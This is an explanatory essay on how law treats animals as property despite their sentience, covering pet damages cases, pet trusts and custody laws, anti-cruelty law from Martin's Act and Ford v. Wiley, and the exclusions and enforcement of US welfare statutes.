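# Animals as Legal Property Despite Sentience and Welfare Laws

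## What it means in law to own an animal

Almost every legal system treats animals as property. A person or a company can own a dog, a dairy herd or a laboratory mouse, and can sell it or have it killed, much as a car's owner can sell or scrap it. Most of these legal systems also forbid cruelty to animals, and many of their statutes now describe animals as sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Legislators evidently believe that dogs are sentient, since they punish people for beating their dogs but not for beating their carpets. But an animal that is legally recognized as sentient can still be owned, and how courts treat it depends mostly on its status as property.

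### Persons and things

Lawyers divide the world into persons and things. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both. A legal thing is an entity that someone can own and that has no legal rights. An animal has property status when the law classifies it as a legal thing.

In *Animals as Property* (1996), Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, found the same division in both of the main Western legal traditions, the common law of England and its former colonies and the civil law of continental Europe. To explain what follows from this division, he quoted an older writer on property, Reinold Noyes, who said that legal relations exist only between persons. A horse can therefore be the subject of a legal dispute but not a party to it.

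"Person" is a technical term in law, and the line between persons and things has never depended on the ability to feel pain, or on species alone. A company is a legal person that can own buildings, sign contracts and sue, though it feels nothing. It can also own pigs, which the law treats as things even though they can suffer. Roman law also let people own other people as slaves, and Francione notes that slaves in America counted formally as both persons and property, while in practice their owners' interests overrode all of theirs.

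The rights at issue in most disputes about animals are claim-rights, which consist in a duty that another party owes to the right-holder. For example, if a driver owes a dog's owner a duty to take reasonable care not to damage her property, she has a claim-right against him and can sue if he carelessly runs over the dog. In that lawsuit, the dog is the damaged property. On the traditional view, the driver has done the dog no legal wrong, because nobody can owe a duty to a thing.

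### How the classification came down from Rome

Gaius, a Roman jurist of the second century, divided the law in his textbook into persons, things and actions (lawsuits), and the emperor Justinian's lawyers kept that order in the sixth century. Livestock counted as things. Oxen, horses, mules and donkeys belonged, with slaves and Italian land, to a class of especially valuable goods that an owner could transfer only by a formal ceremony.

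Roman law had a separate rule for wild animals, since nobody had bred or bought them. A wild animal belonged to no one until somebody caught it, and then to the captor for as long as he kept control of it. If it escaped and recovered its natural freedom, it became ownerless again and the next person could take it. The jurists made an exception for animals that come and go, such as pigeons and bees, which remained the owner's property as long as they kept the habit of returning.

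William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769) trained generations of lawyers in England and America, wrote that a man may own tame animals, such as horses and sheep, as absolutely as any lifeless object. In wild animals he has only a qualified property, which ends when they escape. Blackstone held that dogs and other animals kept for pleasure had no intrinsic value in law because they did not serve as food. Stealing one was therefore not larceny, although the owner could sue for the loss.

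In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court decided how close a hunter must come to catching an animal before he owns it. Post was chasing a fox with hounds. Pierson saw the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. The court sided with Pierson because pursuit alone does not make a hunter the owner; he must kill the animal, trap it or wound it so badly that it cannot escape. Governments now use hunting and fishing laws to control who may take which animals, but the old rule still explains why a trout in a river has no private owner until someone catches it.

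The modern codes of continental Europe kept this classification. The French Civil Code of 1804 classed animals as movable goods, except for those an owner had placed on his land to work it, which counted as part of the land. The German code, in force from 1900, treated animals like any other thing. Both codes now contain a declaration to the contrary, but property rules still apply to animals under each. The United States has no such declaration, and the American law firm Venable (2025) describes pets as property in all 50 states.

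### What an owner may do

Ownership is a bundle of powers, and an animal's owner has nearly all of them. She may sell the animal, give it away or lend it. She may breed from it, and the young of a female she owns are hers too. She may keep it in a house, a stall or a cage, use it for food, work, research or display, and leave it to someone in her will. She may also kill it or pay someone to kill it, even if it is healthy. In general she needs no reason for any of this, since an owner may do whatever no law forbids. She can also stop other people from taking or using the animal. A neighbour who thinks the dog next door is miserable may report it to the authorities, but he risks a charge of theft if he takes the dog home.

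Some limits on ownership protect other people, as they do with cars and swimming pools. In 2025 New York's highest court allowed a postal carrier to sue in negligence over a dog bite, overturning its earlier rule against such claims. In *DeBlase v Hill*, a Brooklyn trial judge treated that decision as a sign that courts will revisit old doctrine about animals (Maslow, 2025). Other limits protect the animal, chiefly the anti-cruelty and welfare laws that restrict how an owner may treat it.

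A smaller group of rules limits ownership itself. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, lists several in its overview *How Animals Differ from Other Types of “Property” Under the Law*. After a conviction for cruelty, a court may bar the offender from owning or possessing any animal for a time. California and Maryland require pet shops to get their cats, dogs and rabbits from shelters and rescue groups, so a breeder who owns a litter of puppies cannot sell them through a shop there. The group is right to see a real difference between animals and other property, since no court bars a person from owning furniture for breaking a chair.

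Francione thinks these differences are superficial. Property, he writes, exists "only as a means to the ends of persons", and most rules about the treatment of animals let the owner choose those ends. One way to test this view is to look at cases where someone other than the owner injures the animal, because a court then has to put a monetary value on the harm.

### What an injured dog is worth

Suppose a woman buys a dog for 600 dollars and could still sell it for that much just before a careless driver hits it. The injured dog would sell for 200 dollars, and the vet charges 5,000 dollars to save it. What the driver owes her depends on her state's rule.

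| Rule | What the court counts | She recovers (dollars) | Vet's bill left for her to pay (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | The fall in sale price, from 600 to 200 | 400 | 4,600 |
| Reasonable veterinary costs | The bill, if the treatment was reasonable | 5,000 | 0 |
| Veterinary costs and emotional loss | The bill, and a sum for her distress | 5,000 and whatever the court adds | 0 |

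Under the market-value rule, the ordinary rule for damaged goods, the owner gets the fall in the object's value or the reasonable cost of repair, whichever is less. This makes sense for a car. If a repair costs more than the car is worth, the sensible course is to scrap it and buy another like it, and the wrongdoer should not have to pay extra because the owner was fond of the old one. By the same logic, if treating an injured dog costs more than the dog is worth, putting it down is the economical choice. Even if the injury left the woman's dog with no sale value, she could not get more than 600 dollars. An owner who took in an old stray would get close to nothing.

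The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Ohio Appeals Court Rules Dogs are Worth More Than “Fair Market Value”* describes the case of Jamie Rego, whose five-month-old pit bull suffered three broken legs when another man's dog attacked it. Rego had spent more than $10,000 on treatment. In January 2016 the Toledo Municipal Court awarded him $400, reasoning that dogs are personal property and their market value caps the damages. He appealed, and the higher court accepted that a dog could be worth more than its market value.

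In California, *Kimes v. Grosser* (Marchiano, 2011) had already let the owner of a cat shot by neighbours claim the cost of treatment, even where it exceeded the cat's market value. The next year, *Martinez v. Robledo* (Doi Todd, 2012) confirmed that the owner of an injured pet may recover the reasonable and necessary costs of its care. The court heard two lawsuits together. According to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Argument for an Animal's Intrinsic Value*, one owner had spent $20,789.81 on a dog with a gunshot wound and the other $37,766.06 on repairing a botched operation. The California Court of Appeal reasoned that capping damages at market value would leave the owner to bear the cost of treatment whatever the wrongdoer had done.

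A jury still decides what is "reasonable". It could find that 5,000 dollars was too much to spend on a dog with little chance of recovery, and award less. But the purchase price no longer caps the award. *CACI No. 3903O. Injury to Pet* (2013), California's model jury instruction on the point, published by Justia, explains that market value is often the wrong measure because pets "generally have no value to anyone except the owner".

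The Californian courts award the cost of the veterinary bill because the dog matters to its owner. Even under this reform, the money goes to the owner, and none of the three rules counts the dog's pain when calculating damages. If the owner had broken the dog's leg herself, nobody would have a claim for damages.

### Whether grief counts

In 2013 the Texas Supreme Court considered whether a family could recover for the emotional loss of their dog. Avery, a mixed-breed, had escaped from the Medlen family's yard in Fort Worth in 2009, and animal control had picked him up. Jeremy Medlen did not have enough money with him for the fees, so the shelter hung a "hold for owner" tag on the cage. A shelter worker, Carla Strickland, mistakenly put Avery on the euthanasia list anyway. Because Avery had little or no market value, the family sued her for his sentimental or intrinsic value. An intermediate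 court let the claim proceed, but the Texas Supreme Court rejected it for reasons Willett (2013) gave in *Strickland v. Medlen*.

The governing precedent was *Heiligmann v. Rose*, an 1891 case in which the owner of three poisoned Newfoundlands recovered 25 dollars a dog. One of the dogs had used different barks for a man, a woman and a child. Willett drew from the case the rule that the owner of a dead dog recovers its market value, if it has any, or else an economic value that comes from its "usefulness and services", without counting the owner's affection.

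The Medlens had a good reply. Since 1963 Texas courts have let the owner of a destroyed heirloom, such as a wedding veil, recover for its sentimental value, so if a dog is property, its owner should be able to do the same. The family pointed out that they could have claimed for sentimental value if Avery had died long before and Strickland had destroyed his stuffed body. Willett answered that attachment to an heirloom is sentimental while attachment to a living dog is emotional, and that lost companionship is a kind of personal injury rather than damage to property. This is not very convincing by itself, because it leaves the stronger attachment without a remedy. Willett partly conceded this when he wrote that the law is "no stranger to incongruity".

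Willett's argument from human relationships is better. Texas courts award damages for lost companionship when someone loses a spouse, parent or child, but in almost no other case. A woman whose brother or closest friend dies through someone's carelessness cannot recover them. Awarding them to the Medlens would have treated the loss of a dog as more serious than the loss of a brother. Willett also relied on warnings from kennel clubs and veterinary associations that such claims would raise the price of veterinary care and lead poorer families to leave their pets untreated. That may be true, but these were predictions, and veterinarians would be among the people facing the new lawsuits. He left any change to the legislature.

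A Texas court might award more than 400 dollars in the example of the 600-dollar dog. In a footnote that the chief justice declined to join, Willett wrote that a dog's actual value can include veterinary expenses. But actual value applies only where nobody can establish a market value, and the driver would cite the 600 dollars the woman had paid as evidence of one. It is not clear from the opinion how the court would decide.

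Legislatures elsewhere had already set maximum awards. Willett reported in 2013 that Tennessee allowed up to 5,000 dollars for non-economic loss when someone killed a companion dog or cat. Maryland allowed market value and veterinary costs up to a total of 7,500 dollars, enough to cover the bill in the example. A few courts have awarded more without a statute. In 2012 a Louisiana appeal court upheld an award of 10,000 dollars for the mental anguish of two owners whose dog had died in a road accident.

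The Brooklyn case has received the most attention, though its holding is narrow. On July 4, 2023, Nan DeBlase was crossing a street with her son Trevor's dachshund, Duke, on a leash when a driver ran a stop sign, killed Duke and nearly hit her. Under New York's "zone of danger" rule, a bystander may recover for emotional distress if she sees an immediate family member die or suffer serious injury while she is in danger herself. The state's highest court extended "immediate family" to a grandchild in 2021. Justice Maslow applied the same considerations (legal recognition, social attitudes and common sense) and concluded that Duke was also immediate family.

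Maslow then limited the ruling to a person who sees a negligent driver kill the family pet while she is holding its leash and is in danger herself. Nan, who did not own Duke, may therefore claim for her distress. Trevor, who owned him, may not, because he was not there, but he can recover Duke's "intrinsic value" and the veterinary and burial costs. The family had asked for 1,500 dollars for the dog and 479.84 for the vet. Because the ruling depends mostly on the danger to Nan, it gives less support than the headlines suggested to the idea that animals are more than property. In the example of the 600-dollar dog, which survives, the owner would get nothing for distress even if she had been holding the leash, because the exception as Maslow worded it requires the pet's death.

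The ruling may not last, either. Maslow distinguished his case from two appellate decisions that refused such damages when motorists killed dogs, on the ground that neither plaintiff had clearly been holding the leash. But the trial judge in one of them had said that the rule applied only to a family member "who is a person", which would exclude a dog whether or not the plaintiff held its leash. *Dog declared immediate family member by New York Judge*, a 2025 report in the veterinary publication dvm360, described the ruling as under appeal. The New York State Veterinary Medical Society, which had backed the driver's side, called the ruling very narrow but worried that narrow rulings lead to broader ones. Venable notes that most American courts still refuse damages for distress over a pet's negligent injury or death because they refuse them for other property.

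### Pet trusts and custody

Two kinds of statute fit the property model less easily, because they direct someone to attend to the animal's own interests.

A pet trust lets an owner provide for her cat after she dies. She cannot leave the cat money, because it is legally a thing and cannot own anything. If she leaves the cat and some money to a friend, the friend owns both and may have the cat put down and keep the money. Under a trust, a trustee holds the money and must spend it on the cat's care. If he does not, a person whom the owner named or a court appoints can take him to court. New York passed its statute in 1996, and the Animal Legal Defense Fund reports that nearly every state now recognises enforceable trusts for animals. The group adds that nobody can set up a trust like this for property that does not feel. Such property cannot benefit from a trust, but lawyers have long used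 similar trusts for the upkeep of graves, so a trust for an animal does not make the animal a legal person.

Courts used to divide a separating couple's pets along with the furniture. Alaska passed a pet custody law in 2016 that lets judges consider the animal's well-being, and Illinois and California followed in the next two years. New York's 2021 law requires the court to consider a companion animal's best interest when awarding possession, and its sponsors wrote in their memorandum that for many families pets are "the equivalent of children". These laws are an exception to Francione's claim that property serves only its owner's ends, because a judge may give the dog to the spouse who will walk it, even if the other one paid for it.

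This exception is narrow, however. A court considers the dog's interests only when divorcing spouses both want the dog and ask the court to choose between them. During the marriage, or after the judge has awarded possession, the owner can sell the dog or have it put down without considering its interests. A parent who has won custody of a child has no such power. Most states still don't have these laws.

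The statutes also cover the animals that people already love. Pigs are sentient too, but divorcing couples don't ask judges to decide which spouse would make a pig happier, and few farmers spend 5,000 dollars to save one. If a truck hits a pig, the farmer wants to be compensated for its price, which the market-value rule provides.

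## What anti-cruelty and welfare laws forbid and allow

Anti-cruelty laws make it a crime to cause an animal suffering without a good enough reason. They apply even to the animal's owner, so a farmer may not torture his own pig. They belong to a wider group of welfare laws, which also includes rules for farms, laboratories and zoos. Fraser (2016), in *Legal personhood for animals in New Zealand*, distinguishes older anti-cruelty statutes, which forbid particular acts such as beating a cow, from modern welfare statutes, which also give owners duties such as providing enough water. Francione uses the term "legal welfarism" for the whole approach, in which the law regulates how people treat animals but still lets people own them.

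### From Martin's Act to the Italian reform

Early English law protected animals mainly for the sake of their owners. Fraser reports that Parliament passed fifty-three statutes between 1671 and 1831 on economic matters concerning animals, such as poaching. Because the law treated maiming a horse as a wrong to its owner, an owner could usually maim his own horse legally. In 1809 Lord Erskine proposed a general law against malicious cruelty, telling the House of Lords that animals were "created for our use, but not our abuse". The Commons defeated his bill.

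Thirteen years later the UK Parliament passed *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle*, which made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse, or ill-treat" a horse, mule, ass, cow, sheep or other cattle. People call it Martin's Act after Richard Martin, the MP who promoted it. A magistrate could fine an offender between ten shillings and five pounds, and jail him for up to three months if he did not pay. Fines went to the Crown. Prosecution had to begin within ten days of the offence, and anyone who made a frivolous complaint might have to pay the accused up to twenty shillings.

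The Act made no exception for owners, which was its main novelty. It left out dogs and cats. Parliament added bulls, dogs and other domestic animals in the *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1835, and forbade cruelty to "any animal" in the *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1849.

An anti-cruelty law may be meant to protect animals or people. Parliament might forbid a man to flog his horse because flogging hurts the horse, because it upsets passers-by, or because a man who gets used to flogging horses may become crueller to people. If the law is meant to protect human feelings, courts have little reason to care about cruelty that nobody sees or animals that few people pity.

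Italy recently changed its law on violence against animals. In *La tutela penale degli animali non umani e la legge n. 82* (2025), Gazzola, a lawyer in Venice, explains that the penal code used to address such violence in only two articles. One was a property crime and punished killing or damaging someone else's animal. The other was a minor offence against public morals and punished cruelty. On the traditional view, the cruelty article protected people's sense of pity and kept them from becoming callous. In 1990 Italy's highest criminal court accepted that it also protected animals as living beings that feel pain. A 2004 law created more serious crimes of killing and mistreating animals, but its heading was "crimes against the feeling for animals", and most scholars concluded that it still protected human feelings.

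Italy's 2025 reform, which the Senate approved as *Modifiche al codice penale, al codice di procedura penale e altre disposizioni* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), changed the penal code heading to "crimes against animals". The Ministero della Giustizia (2025) explained that the new heading marks animal welfare as a direct legal interest. The reform also raised the penalties, so a person who kills an animal out of cruelty or without necessity now faces six months to three years in prison and a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 euros. The prison term can reach four years if they tortured the animal or deliberately prolonged its suffering. An owner under investigation for these crimes may not kill or sell the animals before the final judgment, even if the authorities have not seized them. Nobody may keep a pet on a chain except for documented health reasons or temporary safety needs.

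The old property crime still exists alongside the new heading. Someone who needlessly kills a neighbour's cow faces one to four years in prison, longer than the basic term for killing an animal. Gazzola points out that this provision protects only the economic value of livestock.

Article 19-ter limits the reform more seriously by exempting whatever the special laws on hunting, fishing, farming, transport, slaughter, experiments, circuses and zoos provide for. Some legislators wanted to repeal it, but parliament kept it, and the new rules that make companies liable for crimes against animals exclude the same cases. Gazzola calls this legislative schizophrenia, but adds that the courts have read the exemption narrowly. It protects only those who fully obey the special laws, and even they can lose it by inflicting suffering that their activity does not require. An Italian slaughterhouse therefore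 generally risks a cruelty charge only if it breaks the rules on slaughter.

### Ford v. Wiley and the unnecessary suffering test

Courts in England and many other countries judge cruelty by an unnecessary suffering test, under which harming an animal is unlawful only if no accepted human purpose justifies the harm. No anti-cruelty law forbids all suffering, since that would stop a vet from setting a dog's broken leg. The Queen's Bench Division gave the classic account of the test in the English case *Ford v. Wiley* (1889).

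Wiley, a Norfolk farmer, had his men saw the horns off thirty-two oxen. They fixed each animal's head between two oak posts and cut close to the skull with an ordinary saw. One of the men said that you could have heard the animals a mile off and that he would never do it again. Some of the cattle still had pus running down their faces more than three weeks later. Wiley gained between 20 and 40 shillings a head, because hornless cattle sold for more, and he could fit more of them into a yard. The local magistrates acquitted him. On appeal, Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, and Mr Justice Hawkins held that the magistrates should have convicted him.

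The judges did not number the steps of their reasoning, but it comes down to three questions.

1. Is the purpose legitimate? Both judges took it for granted that people may use animals for food and work. Hawkins allowed for pain that fits an animal for the part "for which by common consent it is designed", such as the pain of breaking in a horse. He would not let fashion justify docking a horse's tail.
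2. Does the purpose require the suffering? Vets testified that removing just the tips of the horns stopped cattle from butting. A farmer who wanted hornless cattle could buy naturally hornless ones for slightly more. Farmers in nearly all of England had managed without dehorning for twenty years.
3. Is the suffering proportionate? Even if there is no gentler method, the farmer must give up his aim when the pain far outweighs its importance. Coleridge thought that a few pounds for the owner came nowhere near justifying this much pain.

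The judges asked very little at the first step, where nobody had to show that people need beef. They were much stricter at the second, where Coleridge refused to call a practice necessary just because it was profitable. His examples were selling an animal for 40 shillings more and packing a few more animals into a yard or a railway truck.

Wiley's side also relied on Scottish judges who had upheld dehorning because it was customary in the district and the farmers believed it necessary. Hawkins rejected this reasoning, writing that if an honest belief that the law allowed a painful operation were an excuse, it would be hard to see where the excuse would end. He accepted, though, that a reasonable mistake about the facts might be a defence. Later English courts kept to this objective approach. In *Barnard v. Evans* (Hewart, 1925), the court held that the prosecution need not prove that a man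 who had shot a dog knew the harm was unnecessary. In *Isted v. Crown Prosecution Service* (1997), the Divisional Court confirmed that whether harm was necessary is a question of fact, and upheld the conviction of a livestock keeper who had shot a neighbour's dog in his pig pen. Different benches of magistrates may therefore reach different verdicts on similar facts.

Some Irish judges disagreed with the English about dehorning. In an 1885 case, Mr Justice Murphy reasoned that a farmer raises cattle to have them ready for slaughter as soon as possible, so pain that achieves this faster or more cheaply is not unnecessary. He and Coleridge disagreed because they described the farmer's purpose differently. Wiley had other ways to produce beef, but if his purpose was to produce it as cheaply as possible, then it required any painful method that saved money. Under that description, the second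 question could never protect an animal from a profitable practice.

The conflict soon reached Parliament. According to Hansard, the record of its debates, a Norfolk member asked the government in 1891 to make dehorning legal throughout the United Kingdom, a week after five Irish judges had ruled in favour of the practice. Henry Chaplin, the minister for agriculture, had read the judgment in *Ford v. Wiley* and much of the evidence, and he refused. He suggested that a law might permit dehorning for calves under about six months old, whose horns he believed farmers could remove without much pain. English farmers may now dehorn cattle, generally with an anaesthetic. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which now governs cruelty in England and Wales, courts consider whether the defendant could reasonably have avoided the suffering, whether he had a legitimate purpose and whether the suffering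 was proportionate to that purpose.

### A hen in a cage

A battery cage is a bare wire cage in which each hen has less floor space than a sheet of typing paper. She cannot spread her wings, perch or build a nest. Suppose a hen lays 300 eggs a year, and caging her instead of keeping her in a barn saves the farmer three cents an egg. He then saves nine dollars a year per hen.

The farmer who cages hens has an acceptable purpose, since the law lets people keep hens for eggs. But on Coleridge's view, he would probably fail the second step. Hens kept in barns also lay eggs, so he needs the cage only to produce them more cheaply, and Coleridge specifically refused to count the gain from packing more animals into a given space. Hawkins imagined a farmer who cut his cattle's hooves to the quick so that they would move less and fatten faster, and he assumed that no legislature would allow it. A cage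 doesn't cut the hen, but it restricts her movement for much the same reason.

The farmer's best argument comes at the third step. A vet in *Ford v. Wiley* testified that dehorning benefited only the owner, whereas caged eggs are cheaper for everyone who buys them, including people who struggle to pay for food. Judges could reasonably differ over how much that counts, but nine dollars is little compared with a year of close confinement.

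McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel over a leaflet that accused it of cruelty, among other things. In 1997 an English judge, Mr Justice Bell, found that the battery cages of the hens that laid the company's eggs restricted the birds' movement so severely as to be cruel. McDonald's had argued that a normal and lawful farming practice could not be cruel. Bell answered that this would let the food industry decide what cruelty is.

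Many American states' anti-cruelty laws contain a customary-practice exemption, a clause that excludes normal industry practice. In Iowa, a leading egg state, the law on neglected livestock uses "customary animal husbandry practices" as the standard for a farmer's care. If most egg farmers there use cages, a court can rule for the farmer without asking whether a barn would do as well or whether the difference in cost justifies the hens' suffering.

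Under such a clause, farmers can make a painful method lawful by adopting it widely enough. The outcome of Wiley's case would have depended on which farmers the court counted, because dehorning was common in parts of Norfolk and almost unknown in the rest of England. The Italian exemption is less permissive. It depends on official rules rather than common industry practice, so legislators can tighten it by changing the rules.

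Courts sometimes reject rules that allow farming practices because they are common. New Jersey's legislature told the state's agriculture department to write standards for the humane treatment of livestock, and the department approved any routine practice that veterinary schools and agricultural colleges commonly taught. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court struck down that blanket approval because a college may teach a practice for reasons unrelated to whether it is humane.

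### Which animals the American statutes leave out

A customary-practice exemption excuses what people do to an animal. Congress can also remove the animal from a statute altogether by defining the word "animal". The Animal Welfare Act is the main federal law on animals in laboratories, zoos and the pet trade. According to the U.S. Code, "animal" in this Act means a live or dead dog, cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster or rabbit, or any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determines people are using for research, exhibition or as a pet. The definition excludes:

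- birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus*, if someone bred them for research
- horses, unless people use them for research
- other farm animals, including livestock and poultry, that people use for food or fibre or to improve breeding, nutrition, farm management, production efficiency or the quality of food and fibre

The US Animal Welfare Act covers only some warm-blooded animals, so it excludes fish, reptiles and insects. Its definition of "animal" includes dead dogs but not live laboratory mice. The Act can protect a pig used in heart surgery experiments, but not a pig raised for meat.

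Congress deliberately added the exclusion for rats, mice and birds in 2002. Leary (2017), writing for an anti-vivisection society, reports that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start writing rules that would cover these animals. After a research lobby failed to have a court throw out the agreement, Congress changed the definition.

Nobody knows how many animals the exclusion affects, because laboratories don't have to report them to the department. They report 700,000 to 800,000 covered animals in a typical recent year. The campaign group PETA's *Rats, Mice, and Birds Deserve Protection Under the Animal Welfare Act* estimates that rats, mice and birds make up about 95 percent of all laboratory animals, which would mean roughly 14 million. In 2021 Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal veterinarian, extrapolated from the records of large research institutions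 and got about 111 million rats and mice a year, which other researchers dispute. Laboratories with federal health funding must follow separate guidelines that cover mice, so PETA is wrong to suggest that no other federal rules protect these animals. But a private company that takes no such money can experiment on mice without following either set of rules.

The other main federal statute, the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act, applies to "cattle, calves, horses, mules, sheep, swine, and other livestock". Two methods count as humane under the Act. A slaughterer may make the animal insensible to pain by a blow, a gunshot, electricity, gas or another quick method before shackling or cutting it. A slaughterer may also follow a religion's ritual requirements if they call for cutting both carotid arteries at once with a sharp instrument, so that the animal loses consciousness from lack of blood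 to the brain.

The list of animals in the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act does not mention chickens or turkeys. In *Treatment of Live Poultry Before Slaughter* (2005), the Food Safety and Inspection Service, the USDA branch that inspects slaughterhouses, acknowledged that no specific federal statute on humane slaughter covers them. It reminded companies to follow "good commercial practices", a standard from a poultry inspection law. Animal groups argued that the act's term "other livestock" includes poultry, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed their challenge in *Levine v. Vilsack* (2009) because they lacked standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Friedrich (2015) calculates in *Still in the Jungle* that chickens and turkeys make up more than 98 percent of the land animals that Americans slaughter.

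| Animals in the United States | Animal Welfare Act | Humane Methods of Slaughter Act | Rough number each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, monkeys, rabbits and other covered animals in laboratories | Applies | Does not apply | 750,000 |
| Rats and mice bred for research | Does not apply | Does not apply | 14 million to 111 million |
| Cattle, pigs and sheep raised for food | Does not apply | Applies at slaughter | 160 million |
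| Chickens and turkeys raised for food | Does not apply | Does not apply | Over 9 billion |

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and more than 70 billion of them are chickens. The organization counts fish by weight, so estimates of their number are much rougher, but they exceed a trillion including wild catches.

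### How often anyone enforces these laws

Local councils and a government agency do most of the enforcement on British farms. The Animal Law Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2022 that inspectors had visited fewer than 3 percent of the country's farms in the previous year. Coverage is a little better than that figure suggests, because officials concentrate on farms they consider risky, but the foundation also found that fewer than one complaint in a hundred led to a prosecution. The law nonetheless allows severe penalties. In 2021 Parliament raised the maximum sentence for cruelty in England and Wales from six months to five years.

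The US Animal Welfare Act requires inspectors to visit every registered research laboratory at least once a year. It does not cover animals on ordinary farms, so no federal official routinely visits to check how they live. Federal inspectors do work in slaughterhouses. A farmers' legal guide from SARE, a federally funded farm research programme, counts 74 enforcement actions for inhumane handling between June 2023 and July 2024. Of these, 87 percent concerned stunning, and most were against small plants. Seventy-four is very few for some 160 million animals, but the count alone does not show whether nearly every plant obeys the law or inspectors miss most violations.

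The U.S. Department of Agriculture's power to fine people under the Animal Welfare Act is now in doubt. The department used to bring such cases before its own administrative judges, and it can seek up to $14,575 per violation. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud in in-house proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury. The law firm Duane Morris pointed out in *Supreme Court Guts USDA's Power to Assess Civil Penalties* (2024) that the agriculture department uses the same kind of proceeding. According to the campaign group Rise for Animals, the Act gives the department no way to seek fines in an ordinary court instead, and the department has not fined any research facility since the decision.

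Legal Reader reports that the Animal Welfare Institute, another advocacy group, examined enforcement records from January 2020 to August 2025 and found a shift in enforcement after *Jarkesy*. Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States*, lists mislabelled actions, wrong attachments and broken links in the department's database, which the researchers tried to correct from other sources. A new administration also took office seven months after the decision, so it is hard to know how much of the change *Jarkesy* caused.

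The department may have given up more than the Court required. Courthouse News reports that a legal expert named Winders argues that fines under the Animal Welfare Act fall within an exception for claims that agencies have historically resolved without courts. A federal court in North Carolina accepted a similar argument about fines under the Horse Protection Act. The Pacific Legal Foundation, whose client lost that case, disagrees with the ruling in *Court rules against horse owner's constitutional challenge to USDA adjudication structure*. It is also suing over the Animal Welfare Act itself on behalf of the Wilsons' family business, as described in *Federal lawsuit filed to stop the USDA's unconstitutional in-house tribunals*. Until a higher court decides, people who violate the Act have good reason to contest any fine.

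Federal officials have turned to other methods in 2026, mainly to protect dogs. In February Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors to give priority to animal cases. Her memorandum, described in Mondaq's *Department Of Justice Elevates Animal Welfare Enforcement*, covers the slaughter statute, the Animal Welfare Act and laws against animal fighting. *Inside Pam Bondi's aggressive push to crack down on animal cruelty crimes*, from CBS News, cites sources who said the agriculture department has sometimes become quicker to suspend or revoke dog breeders' licences. In one early case, agents searched the property of a Texas breeder accused of shooting her dogs, and she gave the dogs up. She was charged federally with operating without a licence, a misdemeanour, and with wire fraud, a felony. The more serious federal charge therefore concerns her customers, to whom she allegedly lied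 about the dogs' pedigree. She also faced state charges for cruelty.

In September the department promised new standards, staff and training for the oversight of companion animals (*USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare*, WTAQ, 2026). None of this has changed what the statutes cover. *Federal Agencies Ordered To Prioritize Animal Welfare Enforcement* (Mondaq) notes that the February initiative creates no new legal obligations, so a later administration could drop it. The Cherokee Chronicle Times reports that the department's lawyers have argued that it has no duty to enforce the Animal Welfare Act at all, less than two weeks after its head said that enforcement was increasing.

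### Bans that override the industry

Welfare law sometimes stops a profitable practice. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, although it still allows larger cages with a nest and a perch. A ban like this avoids most of the problems with the unnecessary suffering test. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a particular hen suffered or that her suffering was disproportionate, because the cage itself is illegal and an inspector can see it.

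German law goes further by requiring a reasonable ground for killing an animal, even painlessly. Male chicks from egg-laying breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so German hatcheries used to kill about 45 million of them a year soon after hatching. An English court applying the unnecessary suffering test would have little basis to object if the chicks died instantly. But in June 2019 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that the hatcheries' economic interest was not enough to count as a reasonable ground.

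The hatcheries still won the case. The court let them continue until they had a practical way to determine the sex of a chick inside the egg, because it thought they needed time to change a practice that the authorities had long accepted. Parliament banned the killing from January 2022, so custom protected the industry for two and a half years. In Iowa, custom could have excused the practice indefinitely.

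California's Proposition 12 has had the widest effect in the United States. About 63 percent of voters approved it in 2018. It requires cage-free housing for laying hens, at least 24 square feet for each breeding pig, and a minimum amount of space for each veal calf. Shops in the state may not sell eggs, pork or veal from animals kept in worse conditions, wherever the farm is. Since California imports nearly all its pork, farmers in other states bear most of the cost of compliance.

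Pork producers argued that a California law unconstitutionally regulated farms outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote that voters and legislators are better placed than judges to weigh the producers' costs against Californians' moral objections. In *Ford v. Wiley*, by contrast, two judges did this kind of weighing themselves. The producers' opponents did not have to prove that a pig in a narrow crate suffers unnecessarily, because voters had already approved the law.

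In July 2025 the federal government sued California, claiming that a federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's standards for eggs. Pork producers still oppose the state's rules for pigs and have asked Congress to override them. A simple majority can override such protections, just as it can enact them.

Even so, Proposition 12 and similar laws have changed how many animals live. About two-fifths of American laying hens now live outside cages, partly because of these laws and partly because of promises by supermarkets and restaurant chains. Proposition 12 gives sows more room but sets no minimum space for their piglets as they are raised for pork. It does not cover chickens raised for meat, which make up most of the animals Americans slaughter.

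## Why legal protection is not the same as an enforceable right

A man fined for beating his dog has broken a legal duty, but it is less clear whether he has violated a right of the dog's. The dog has a claim-right only if the man owed the duty to the dog. He may instead have owed it to the public, just as a duty not to demolish a historic house protects the house but is not owed to it. Legal philosophers have two main theories about how to tell to whom a duty is owed.

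### Two theories of rights

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the will theory, which holds that a right belongs to the person who controls the corresponding duty. If a driver carelessly dents a woman's car, she can sue him, settle or let the matter drop, and she could have given him permission to dent it in the first place. Hart called a person with this kind of control a "small scale sovereign". A dog can't permit a beating, insist on a prosecution or call one off, so it has no right under the will theory.

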